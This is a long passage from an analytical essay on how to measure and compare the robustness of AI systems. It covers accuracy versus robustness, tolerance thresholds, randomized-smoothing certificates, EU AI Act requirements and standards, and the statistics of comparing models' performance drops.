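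For Qwen, the balanced drop is still fairly steady, at 5 to 8 points. But Qwen was as accurate on original pairs at the highest rating as at the lowest. The ratings describe how hard a problem is to solve, and comparing two finished solutions may not get harder at the same rate. If the task was about equally hard for Qwen at every level, the competence view also predicts a steady drop. Mistral was less accurate at the higher ratings, but its balanced drop shrank as its accuracy approached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Neither model therefore provides a clear test of the competence view.

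Training can improve a model's performance after a change while barely affecting its baseline performance. Oza and colleagues gave Qwen additional training on an equal mix of original and edited pairs at the lowest rating. Its accuracy on edited pairs rose from 69.2 to 84.2 per cent, while its accuracy on original pairs went from 80.6 to 80.9. Balancing the answers doesn't remove the gain on edited pairs. The improvement carried over to the four higher ratings, where accuracy on edited pairs rose by 9 to 20 points and accuracy on original pairs moved by two points at most.

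Defenders of the competence view can reasonably reply that Qwen learned a new skill. Before the training, it recognised nearly every pair of identical programs as equivalent, but noticed the difference in only 30.5 per cent of such pairs after a breaking edit. Recognising identical programs requires no understanding of code, whereas finding a broken line does. Breaking edits also change the right answer, so they fall outside the kind of robustness that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied. With only harmless edits, Qwen's accuracy on identical programs fell by just one point, from 99 to 98 per cent. But GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, fell from 100 to 90.5 per cent on such pairs, so perfect baseline accuracy did not prevent the drop.

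### Different properties can still go together

Freiesleben and Grote argue on conceptual grounds that generalization, the ability to do well on new cases of the same kind as the training data, is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A test of generalization holds the environment fixed, while robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes.

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from the ability to generalize to different kinds of data. They argue that a claim of robustness has to specify which data the model should handle and how much performance it may lose, and that the notion of generalizing to different data leaves both open. They also argue that robustness can't be reduced to extrapolation, which is prediction outside the range of the training data. Extrapolation assumes that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, but robustness can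 also concern changes in that relation.

These arguments show that being robust and being good at the task are different concepts, but one could still predict the other well, as a person's height predicts their arm span. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues can therefore accept all of Freiesleben and Grote's arguments and still maintain that measuring accuracy is enough in practice.

Rabanser and colleagues address this practical objection in an appendix. They grant that a perfectly accurate model would also be consistent and would be right to express complete confidence. But they call the point practically vacuous, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Of two imperfect agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its developers can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks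 each time.

Perfect accuracy in the baseline condition doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy in a changed one. In ToolRobustBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed every unaltered task but failed about a quarter of the altered ones. A separate test of robustness would be redundant only if a system were perfectly accurate under every change in the set, and an evaluator would have to run that test to find out. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues limit their conclusion to light changes that preserve meaning, and name tool use as a setting where it may not hold.

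### An experiment that could decide it

The two views make different predictions about models that are equally good at a task. Let a be a model's accuracy on the original version of a task and r its robustness on that task, by whatever measure the evaluator chooses. Robustness can then be written as

r = f(a) + u + v + e,

where f(a) is the robustness to expect at that accuracy, u belongs to the model, v belongs to the task and e is random error. If robustness is a by-product of competence, u should be close to zero for every model. If it is a separate property, some models should have a clearly positive or negative u, and an evaluator who has estimated it on some tasks should be able to predict how the model will do on others. Effective robustness uses the same idea of a departure from a trend, but for one test at a time.

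The evaluator would measure accuracy and robustness on separate runs, so that chance errors in one measurement don't affect the other. Every original question would also need repeated runs, so that ordinary randomness doesn't count as sensitivity to the change. The most direct comparison would use only questions that each model has mastered, for example those it gets right in 20 out of 20 runs. A model with an 86 per cent chance of success on a question will still pass such a test about one time in 20, so the evaluator should run the original questions again alongside the altered ones and compare the two failure rates.

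The changes must leave the correct answer and the evidence for it unchanged, and people should attempt both the original and altered versions to confirm that the altered one is no harder. The changes must also be strong enough to cause failures, unlike most of the faults and interface changes in Rabanser's tests.

After allowing for accuracy, gpt-oss-120b was ahead of gpt-oss-20b by about 21 points on BoolQ and 34 on MMLU, which hints at a lasting difference between the models. But Ashury-Tahan and colleagues picked out these two cases because the gaps were large. On IMDB, where both models were 97 per cent accurate, the gap was at most 13 points, because all nine models fell within a 13-point range.

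A second part of the experiment would train two copies of one model. One would practise more tasks in their usual form, and the other would practise the same tasks in many forms, until both were equally accurate on the originals. The experiment would then test both on kinds of change that neither had met in training. If they coped equally well, accuracy would be a sufficient guide to robustness for that model and those changes. If the copy trained on many forms did better, developers could train robustness separately from accuracy, and evaluators would have to measure it separately. The result might well differ between rephrased questions and failing tools, so each kind of change would need its own comparison.

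## Degrees, thresholds and pass-or-fail verdicts

Retention, shortfall and effective robustness are all numbers, but someone approving a vehicle for winter roads needs a yes or no answer. Freiesleben and Grote's definition gives that answer once the user chooses a tolerance. Jensen and colleagues reject the idea that systems are either robust or not.

### Does "relative" imply "continuous"?

Jensen and colleagues call robustness relative because a change can make a task harder even for an optimal system. They say this also implies that robustness is continuous.

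A relative standard, which compares one system with another, can still give a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose an evaluator calls a vehicle robust if its trip completion rate falls no more than the best possible vehicle's would. If snow blocks the road on five trips in a hundred, the best possible vehicle's rate falls by five percentage points. A vehicle that drops from 98 to 93 per cent therefore passes, and one that drops from 98 to 90 per cent fails.

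A degree doesn't need a comparison with other systems either. All four combinations are possible:

| Judged against | Verdict | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own baseline | Loses at most five points | Loses eight points |
| The best possible vehicle | Loses no more than the best vehicle | Loses three points more than the best vehicle |

The argument from Jensen and colleagues rules out a standard that counts a system as robust only if its performance doesn't change at all, but other yes-or-no standards are possible.

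The simpler reason robustness comes in degrees is that losses vary in size. A vehicle can lose one point, eight or fifty, and this would be true even if changes in conditions never affected the best possible performance. Jensen and colleagues are therefore right that robustness is a matter of degree, but not because it is relative. The phrase "more or less robust than alternative systems" also suggests that an evaluator can always rank two systems, which is false when one vehicle copes better with rain and the other with roadworks.

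### From a loss to a verdict and back

People's heights vary continuously, but an attendant at a fairground ride with a minimum height of 140 centimetres either admits a child or doesn't. A tolerance works in the same way. Write L for a system's largest loss under any change in the change set, and α for the tolerance. The rule is

pass if L ≤ α, and otherwise fail.

If an evaluator tested the vehicle that lost eight points against every tolerance, the verdict would change from fail to pass at eight points. The smallest tolerance a system meets therefore equals its measured loss, L, so the full list of verdicts contains the same information as L.

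This removes most of the conflict between the two definitions. Freiesleben and Grote call robustness a binary predicate, but they also write that a target often only has to remain stable "to a certain degree", and the tolerance is that degree. A pass-or-fail verdict still discards most of the measurement. With a tolerance of five points, a system that loses 4.9 points passes, while systems that lose 5.1 and 50 points both fail.

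An evaluator can also fix the tolerance and find out how strong a change the system withstands. Here are the losses of two invented vehicles, in percentage points, as snowfall increases:

| Snowfall (cm per hour) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Vehicle Q | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

An evaluator can turn verdicts back into degrees by varying either the strength of the change or the tolerance, and the two methods can give opposite rankings. With a tolerance of five points, P passes at up to 3 centimetres an hour and Q at only up to 2, so P looks more robust. The ranking reverses when the tolerance is varied instead, because P needs a tolerance of at least 20 points to pass over the whole range and Q needs only 8.

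### The case for a yes or a no

An operator has to decide whether to send the vehicle out in the snow, and a number alone isn't enough to settle that. Freiesleben and Grote also want a verdict because they want an assurance that covers the worst case, and such an assurance either holds or doesn't. In their account of robustness, every scenario in the domain counts equally, so a single bad scenario, however unlikely, makes a system non-robust. They contrast this with uncertainty quantification, which estimates how much a result might vary and gives likelier scenarios more weight. They also point out that nobody can assign sensible probabilities to many of the scenarios that matter, such as the conditions a model will meet after deployment.

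These are good reasons to issue verdicts, but they don't show that robustness itself has only two values. An operator who tolerates a five-point loss in performance and one who tolerates a ten-point loss can make opposite decisions about the same vehicle while agreeing on how it performs. Besides approving or rejecting the vehicle, operators can restrict it to light snow or put a human driver on board. Each option needs its own threshold on the same scale of losses.

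A sharp drop in performance makes a better case for the binary view. Jensen and colleagues themselves warn of "cliffs" in systems based on machine learning, where performance collapses with little warning. Vehicle P has one between 3 and 4 centimetres of snow an hour. With any tolerance from 2 points to just under 12, P passes at 3 centimetres and fails at 4, so people who disagree about the right tolerance within that range will still reach the same verdict.

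Even then, the position of the edge is a matter of degree. A vehicle whose performance collapsed at 6 centimetres of snow would be more robust than P. The tests also don't show where between 3 and 4 centimetres the collapse begins, so a careful operator would set the limit below 3 centimetres.

Overall performance can decline gradually even when each individual case has a sharp threshold for failure. For example, if each route becomes impassable at a different level of snowfall, the share of completed trips falls gradually as the snow gets heavier.

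### Certificates

A mathematical proof gives the clearest yes-or-no answer, because it either covers an input or doesn't. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents such a proof for image classifiers. The method works with any existing classifier, called the base classifier. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the base classifier label each one. The most common label is the answer of the new, *smoothed* classifier.

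Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability p_A, and any other label with probability at most p_B. Then no alteration of the picture smaller than R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is a normal quantile, the point with a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. An alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change each of 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

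If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28. Their difference is 2.56, and a quarter of that gives a radius of 0.64.

The proof works because altering a picture shifts its whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the base classifier must give many of the new copies the same label as before. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two possible labels, the original label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ) after a shift of size δ. In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves it at 75 per cent or more. The guaranteed minimum falls to 50 per cent at a shift of 0.64, and beyond that the other label could win. The team also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

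Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the team estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. They allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. If no label is common enough among the copies, the program issues no certificate. A missing certificate doesn't prove that some small alteration would change the answer, so the two outcomes are "proved stable" and "not proved stable" rather than "robust" and "fragile".

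Each picture has its own largest certified radius, so the yes-or-no certificates can again be combined into a curve. *Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate for at least that radius. On 500 ImageNet pictures, it was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1, 19 per cent at 2 and 12 per cent at 3, using the best noise level for each radius. More noise made larger radii possible but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 67 per cent at σ = 0.25 to 44 per cent at σ = 1. Developers therefore have to decide how large an alteration to guard against before they choose σ.

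For any one noise level, certified accuracy falls gradually as the radius grows, then drops abruptly to zero. The abrupt drop comes from the certification procedure rather than a loss of performance. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the estimate of p_A can't support a radius larger than about 3.8σ. A constant classifier, whose answer no alteration could change, would show the same drop.

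The certificate also covers only small alterations. A patch of snow that brightened 1,000 pixels by 100 steps each would be an alteration of size about 12, four times the largest radius in these results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act also requires a pass-or-fail verdict, since providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, must show that their systems comply before selling them. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It gives no numbers, and the two phrases point to different rules. A provider can stop improving a system once it reaches an appropriate level, whereas "as possible" suggests continuing until no further improvement is feasible.

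Recital 74, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, ties the appropriate level of robustness to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The standard is therefore relative and can rise as other systems improve, but a given system still either meets it or doesn't.

Other articles say more about how to reach the verdict. *Article 9* requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. It also requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable", but doesn't specify who judges. *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect, and known circumstances that might affect it. Buyers should therefore be told how robust the system is, as well as that it complies.

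A yes-or-no item can also cover only paperwork. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes an item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A provider could truthfully answer yes even if the reports showed large losses in performance.

### Thresholds for each context

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (November 2025) criticise the Act for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. They argue that no single test or threshold would be enough, because the relevant changes in conditions depend on the use case, the data and the model.

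Researchers tested a classifier that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of adversarial attack, at three strengths each. Another team trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams measured how well the classifier separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the change. A five-point loss in this measure under a deliberate attack is a different risk from a five-point loss in a new country, so the same limit would not be equally sensible for both.

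Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards. General standards would set out the terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the likely disturbances and link them to suitable tests. A public repository would collect methods, benchmarks and experience, and providers could suggest additions, which would be informative but not binding. Tamponi and colleagues want guidance on thresholds to reflect the context and its risks.

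The comparison is a convincing argument against using one threshold for everything. But the proposal gives no numerical thresholds and no method for deriving them from the harm that failures cause, so providers would still have to make the hardest choice, where to set the thresholds, themselves. The proposal should also limit the role of the model's design. The design can determine which attacks are worth trying, but it shouldn't affect how much performance loss is acceptable, since a missed tumour harms the patient equally whatever kind of model missed it.

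### Standards and dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. They are voluntary, but a provider who follows one is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard before submitting it for reference in the EU's Official Journal.

There is no harmonised standard for robustness yet. In May 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of an "AI trustworthiness framework". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed Part 2 as a standard on transparency. DIN, the German standards institute, now lists accuracy as Part 4 of the framework and robustness as Part 5, both as projects that began on 4 August 2026.

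Work on related standards is further along. CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, a standard on quality management, which takes legal effect on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider organises its work and doesn't set a level of robustness. In May 2026 they circulated a draft standard, *AI Risk Management*, which covers the subject of Article 9. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if national members respond positively to the draft, and to deal with members' comments in the next version.

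Lawmakers have also postponed the deadlines. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay will give the standards committee time to publish. Until then, providers preparing for Article 15 have to justify their own thresholds.

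### Who should set the tolerance, and on what evidence

A provider that sets the tolerance alone may be tempted to decide, after measuring a loss of eight points, that ten are acceptable. Article 9 requires providers to set thresholds in advance, but this helps only if someone outside the company can check when the thresholds were set and whether they are strict enough.

Test results show how much performance a system loses, but not how much loss people should have to accept. Whoever is responsible for the consequences should decide that. An operator can decide how many delayed deliveries to tolerate. Patients and pedestrians have little say in which system a hospital or transport company buys, so a regulator should set the limit for risks to them, after consulting them and people who know the work. Developers should supply the measurements and explain what improvements are feasible.

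The evidence for a threshold should start with the consequences of a failure. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 trips a day, and its remote drivers can take over at most 70 of them. The vehicles then have to complete at least 93 per cent of trips, which allows a loss of five points from a baseline of 98. The operator should record both the 93 per cent minimum and the five-point tolerance, because a fleet that fell from 80 to 76 per cent would stay within the tolerance but leave 240 trips a day to the remote drivers.

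The operator also needs an estimate of the best possible performance. If snow blocks the road on five trips in a hundred, even perfect vehicles would hand over 50 trips a day, leaving room for only 20 avoidable failures within the limit. If snow blocks ten in a hundred, no vehicle can meet the limit. Blaming the manufacturer would be unfair, but the remote drivers would still be overwhelmed, so the operator should keep the fleet off those roads or hire more drivers rather than raise the tolerance on the grounds that the loss is unavoidable.

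Finally, the test has to include enough trips to make passing by luck unlikely. Suppose a vehicle's true completion rate in snow is 92 per cent, below the 93 per cent limit. In a test of 100 snowy trips, it would still complete 93 or more about 45 per cent of the time. With 1,000 trips, the chance of completing at least 930 is about 13 per cent.

A regulator can reduce the risk of approving a vehicle that fails too often by requiring strong evidence that the vehicle meets the limit. For example, the regulator could allow at most 56 failures in 1,000 trips instead of 70, so that a vehicle with a true failure rate of 7 per cent or more would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. But a vehicle with a true failure rate of 6.5 per cent, which is within the limit, would then pass only about one time in seven. In a test of 10,000 trips with the same maximum chance of a wrong approval, it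 would pass about 62 per cent of the time. Whoever sets the tolerance should therefore also set the length of the test and the acceptable risk of a wrong verdict.

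## How to state a comparison between two systems

A regulator can test one vehicle against a fixed limit, but a buyer usually has to choose between two. "Vehicle A is more robust than vehicle B" is little help with that choice. A more useful version, with invented figures, would be:

> In tests of the September 2026 software on trips across the city centre, snowfall of up to five centimetres an hour lowered vehicle A's completion rate from 98 to 94 per cent and vehicle B's from 97 to 89. A's rate fell by 4 percentage points less than B's (95 per cent confidence interval: 2 to 6 points, from 2,000 trips per vehicle in each condition). Snow blocked the road on 2 per cent of trips, which no vehicle could have completed.

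A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the test. Each part of the claim prevents a particular mistake:

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | A and B with the September software | People rely on the result after an update has changed one vehicle |
| Task | Trips across the city centre | B may do better on motorways |
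| Change set | Snowfall of up to 5 cm an hour | Readers assume that A also copes better with fog |
| Performance measure | Trips completed without human help | A may complete more trips by taking more risks |
| Scale | Percentage points | Another scale may reverse the order |
| Baseline scores | 98 and 97 per cent | A vehicle that was poor to begin with may look robust |
| Reference | The other vehicle, and the trips that snow made impossible | Readers blame the vehicles for blocked roads |
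| Size | 4 points | Readers mistake a trivial lead for a large one |
| Uncertainty | 2 to 6 points | Readers mistake luck for a difference |

Here A does better on the drop, retention, growth of the error rate and change in log-odds, and saying so would strengthen the claim.

The software version matters because AI systems change often. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence has to come from the exact configuration in use and may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. A general label such as "agent" is too vague, because people use it both for a system that calls a tool and for one that pursues a goal over many steps (Lassiter and Bent, 2026, *Defining AI Agents*).

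### Fair conditions

Both systems should get the same items, tools, number of attempts and computing budget, in both conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much these details can matter. One of its tests, Toolathlon, has 108 office and research tasks that require software tools. Anthropic ran each model three times on every task:

| Model | At least one success in three | Average success | Three successes in three |
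|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.5% | 77.8% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.0% | 79.9% | 71.3% |

Opus 4.8 leads by 6.5 points if one success in three attempts is enough, while Fable 5.1 leads by 1.8 points, or two tasks, if all three attempts must succeed. An evaluator who allowed retries only in the baseline condition would record a drop in performance even if nothing else had changed.

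Fable 5.1 ran with its safety classifiers on, and Opus 4.8 took over when they blocked a request, while the comparison models ran without classifiers. Opus 4.8 completed all or part of 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 runs, and the classifiers ended another four, which counted as failures. This setup is right for estimating what Fable 5.1's customers will experience, but a comparison of products would need the other models' safeguards on too.

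Faults in the testing software can also look like failures of the system. On the public Toolathlon leaderboard, Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 score about three points lower than in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic attributes the gap to runs in which the leaderboard's software recorded no work, which the leaderboard counts as failures. If such runs were more common in the changed condition, the system would look more fragile than it is.

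Running two systems at the same effort setting doesn't guarantee that they use the same amount of compute. At the same setting, Sonnet 5 took an average of 24.5 turns per Toolathlon task and Claude Mythos 5 took 19.8. A system may also have to work much longer to keep its score when conditions change, so evaluators should report how much compute it used in both conditions.

### Why baseline scores belong beside losses

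A system whose performance drops less than another's may still perform worse after conditions change, so a buyer needs the scores as well as the drops. The baseline score also helps readers notice a badly run baseline test, which can make a system look more robust than it is.

Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 0.90 in the baseline condition to 0.80 in the changed condition, so that it retains 89 per cent of its accuracy. If a tight limit on answer length cut off some of its answers in the baseline condition only, its baseline accuracy might be 0.84. Its retention would then rise to 95 per cent, although it would be no better at handling the change.

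The choice of scale matters least when the two systems have similar baseline scores. Evaluators can choose systems whose scores are already close, or adjust a setting such as reasoning effort until the scores match, in which case the claim applies only to those settings. Matching the scores by giving the weaker system easier questions would be unfair, because the change in conditions might affect easy and hard questions differently.

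### How many items a comparison needs

Systems A and B, whose accuracies fell from 0.90 to 0.82 and from 0.50 to 0.44, have drops of 8 and 6 points. Suppose each of the four scores comes from its own 1,000 independent items. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would typically vary from one random set of items to another, is √(p(1 − p) / n) for accuracy p and n items. To get the standard error of the difference between the two drops, we add the four squared standard errors and take the square root:

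√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 1,000) = 0.027.

The two systems' losses differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 2.7 and a 95 per cent interval from −3.3 to 7.3. We can't tell from this test which system lost more points.

Each score would need about 7,050 items for a difference of 2 points to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, the test would reach that threshold only about half the time if the true difference were 2 points. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require about 14,400 items per score, according to the formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

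These calculations assume that the items are independent, but paraphrases of one question are not. If a model always gets all five paraphrases of a question right or all five wrong, 200 questions with five paraphrases each give no more information than 200 single questions. The true standard error is then 2.2 times what the formula gives for 1,000 items. Miller found that allowing for grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, which keeps all paraphrases of a question together.

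### The same items, more than once

Testing the same items in both conditions usually reduces the error considerably. Suppose that A and B each take 1,000 items before and after the change. A then gets 100 items wrong that it got right before, and 20 right that it got wrong before, for a net loss of 80. B loses 90 and gains 30, for a net loss of 60. The drops are still 8 and 6 points, but the evaluator can now calculate the error from the changes on individual items. Each system's results changed on 12 per cent of the items, so the variance of these changes is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.114, for A and 0.12 − 0.06², or 0.116, for B.

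The standard error of the difference between the drops is then √((0.114 + 0.116) / 1,000), or 1.5 points instead of 2.7. A 2-point difference would reach 1.96 standard errors with about 2,200 items. If both systems are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same altered ones, the standard error shrinks further. With a correlation of 0.3 between their item-by-item changes, about 1,550 items would be enough.

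The evaluator should also run each item several times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further repeat helps less, because repeats don't reduce the error that comes from having only 198 questions.

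Setting a model's temperature to zero makes its answers less random, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across a set of true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average accuracy is 67 per cent. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so its accuracy rises to 75 per cent. The evaluator would have measured a different configuration from the one people use.

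Comparing two baseline runs also shows how large an apparent drop can arise by chance alone. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such a test, with two samples from the same model.

### How selection creates a false drop

If an evaluator tests robustness only on questions that a system has already answered correctly, the system's score can fall even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the evaluator keeps the roughly 800 that it got right on one run. Its baseline score on these questions is 100 per cent by construction, but if it answers them again under the same conditions, it will get about 80 per cent right.

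Engstrom and colleagues use coins to explain the same effect. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time. The rigged coins and the remaining fair coins now have the same record, but if they were flipped again, the fair coins would land tails about half the time.

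The bias arose this way in ImageNetV2, the new set of photographs that Recht's team matched to the old one by the share of workers who accepted each label. Most candidate photographs came from a pool with lower acceptance rates, so a new photograph with a high measured rate often had a lower true rate. The original measurements put the new photographs slightly ahead, but when Engstrom and colleagues measured the rates again with 40 workers per image, they found averages of 81 per cent for the new photographs and 85 per cent for the old ones. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, which made the measurements noisier, the models' apparent drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

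The bias also affected comparisons between models. In the original results, each additional point of accuracy on the old photographs came with 1.13 points on the new ones, so more accurate models appeared to lose less. After the correction, the figure was 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09, which is not clear evidence of that advantage.

Matching systems by baseline score can cause the same problem. Suppose the true accuracies in one family of models average 80 per cent and those in another average 70, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each. An evaluator gives every model 100 questions and picks one from each family that scored 75. The model from the stronger family was probably unlucky and the other lucky, so the best estimates of their true accuracies are about 77 and 73. On 100 new questions of the same difficulty, we should expect the first to score about two points higher than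 before and the second about two points lower. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the models or items with one set of results and measuring the baseline with another.

### A published comparison in its full form

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for developers, compares four Claude models on Global-MMLU, a translated version of the MMLU questions. For each language, it gives a model's score as a percentage of the same model's English score, which is retention. The guide is undated, but it lists Fable 5.2, so it is presumably later than the system card of 1 September 2026 for Fable 5.1. In Yoruba, a West African language, retention is 98.5 per cent for Fable 5.2, 96.3 for Opus 5.5, 93.6 for Sonnet 5.5 and 87.0 for Haiku 5.5. In full, the comparison between the first two would be:

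> On Global-MMLU questions in Yoruba, without worked examples and at the highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 kept 98.5 per cent of its English score and Claude Opus 5.5 kept 96.3 per cent of its own, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. The scores exclude up to 1.7 per cent of questions, which safety classifiers blocked or the model left unanswered. No figures were disclosed for the English scores, the number of questions or runs, the confidence interval, the exact share of questions excluded from each score, or human performance on the Yoruba questions.

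Without the English scores, a buyer can't tell which model answers more Yoruba questions correctly. If Opus 5.5 scored 96 per cent in English and Fable 5.2 scored 94, both would get about 92.5 per cent right in Yoruba.

The number of questions is missing, and it also matters. Suppose both models score 95 per cent in English. With 1,000 independent questions per score, the difference of 2.2 points would have a standard error of about 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

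Counting excluded questions as wrong could reverse the order of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's retention could be as low as 96.8 per cent if all its exclusions were in Yoruba, and Opus 5.5's could be as high as 98.0 per cent if all its exclusions were in English. This is an extreme case, but the published figures don't rule it out. The gap between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 is much more secure, because Fable 5.2 would still be ahead by 8 points under the same assumptions.

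Comparing figures from two editions of the guide would also be misleading. Anthropic reported a Yoruba retention of 52.7 per cent for Haiku 4.5 in an earlier edition and 87.0 per cent for Haiku 5.5 in the current one. The earlier figures came from a different set of translations, so some of the improvement may be due to the change in the test.

### When neither system is more robust overall

Sometimes one system is more robust to one change and the other system is more robust to another, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in ToolRobustBench. The evaluator should then report the results for each change separately, unless the user can say how much each change matters.

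The ranking of two systems can also depend on the performance measure. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI agents on multi-step scientific tasks, found that an agent may continue through a task after a change even though its work has become less scientifically reliable. If one agent finishes more of its tasks and another makes fewer scientific errors, their ranking depends on whether finishing tasks or avoiding errors matters more to the user.

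Counting wins is a poor way to compare two systems when each leads on some tests. In an invented example from Miller, one model leads on two tests out of three, but only the other model's single lead is statistically significant. Testing many changes also makes false leads likely. If two systems are equally robust to 20 changes, and the evaluator tests each difference independently at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one difference will appear significant.

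A difference that could be due to chance doesn't show that two systems are equally robust. To show that they are, the evaluator has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 3 points, the interval of −3.3 to 7.3 for A and B would be too wide to show either that they are equally robust or that one is more robust.

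More data would narrow the interval but wouldn't produce an overall winner. If A and B kept their current scores on 14,400 items each per condition, B's smaller drop and A's higher retention would both be statistically significant. The evaluator should then report both results and the four accuracies, without calling either system more robust overall.
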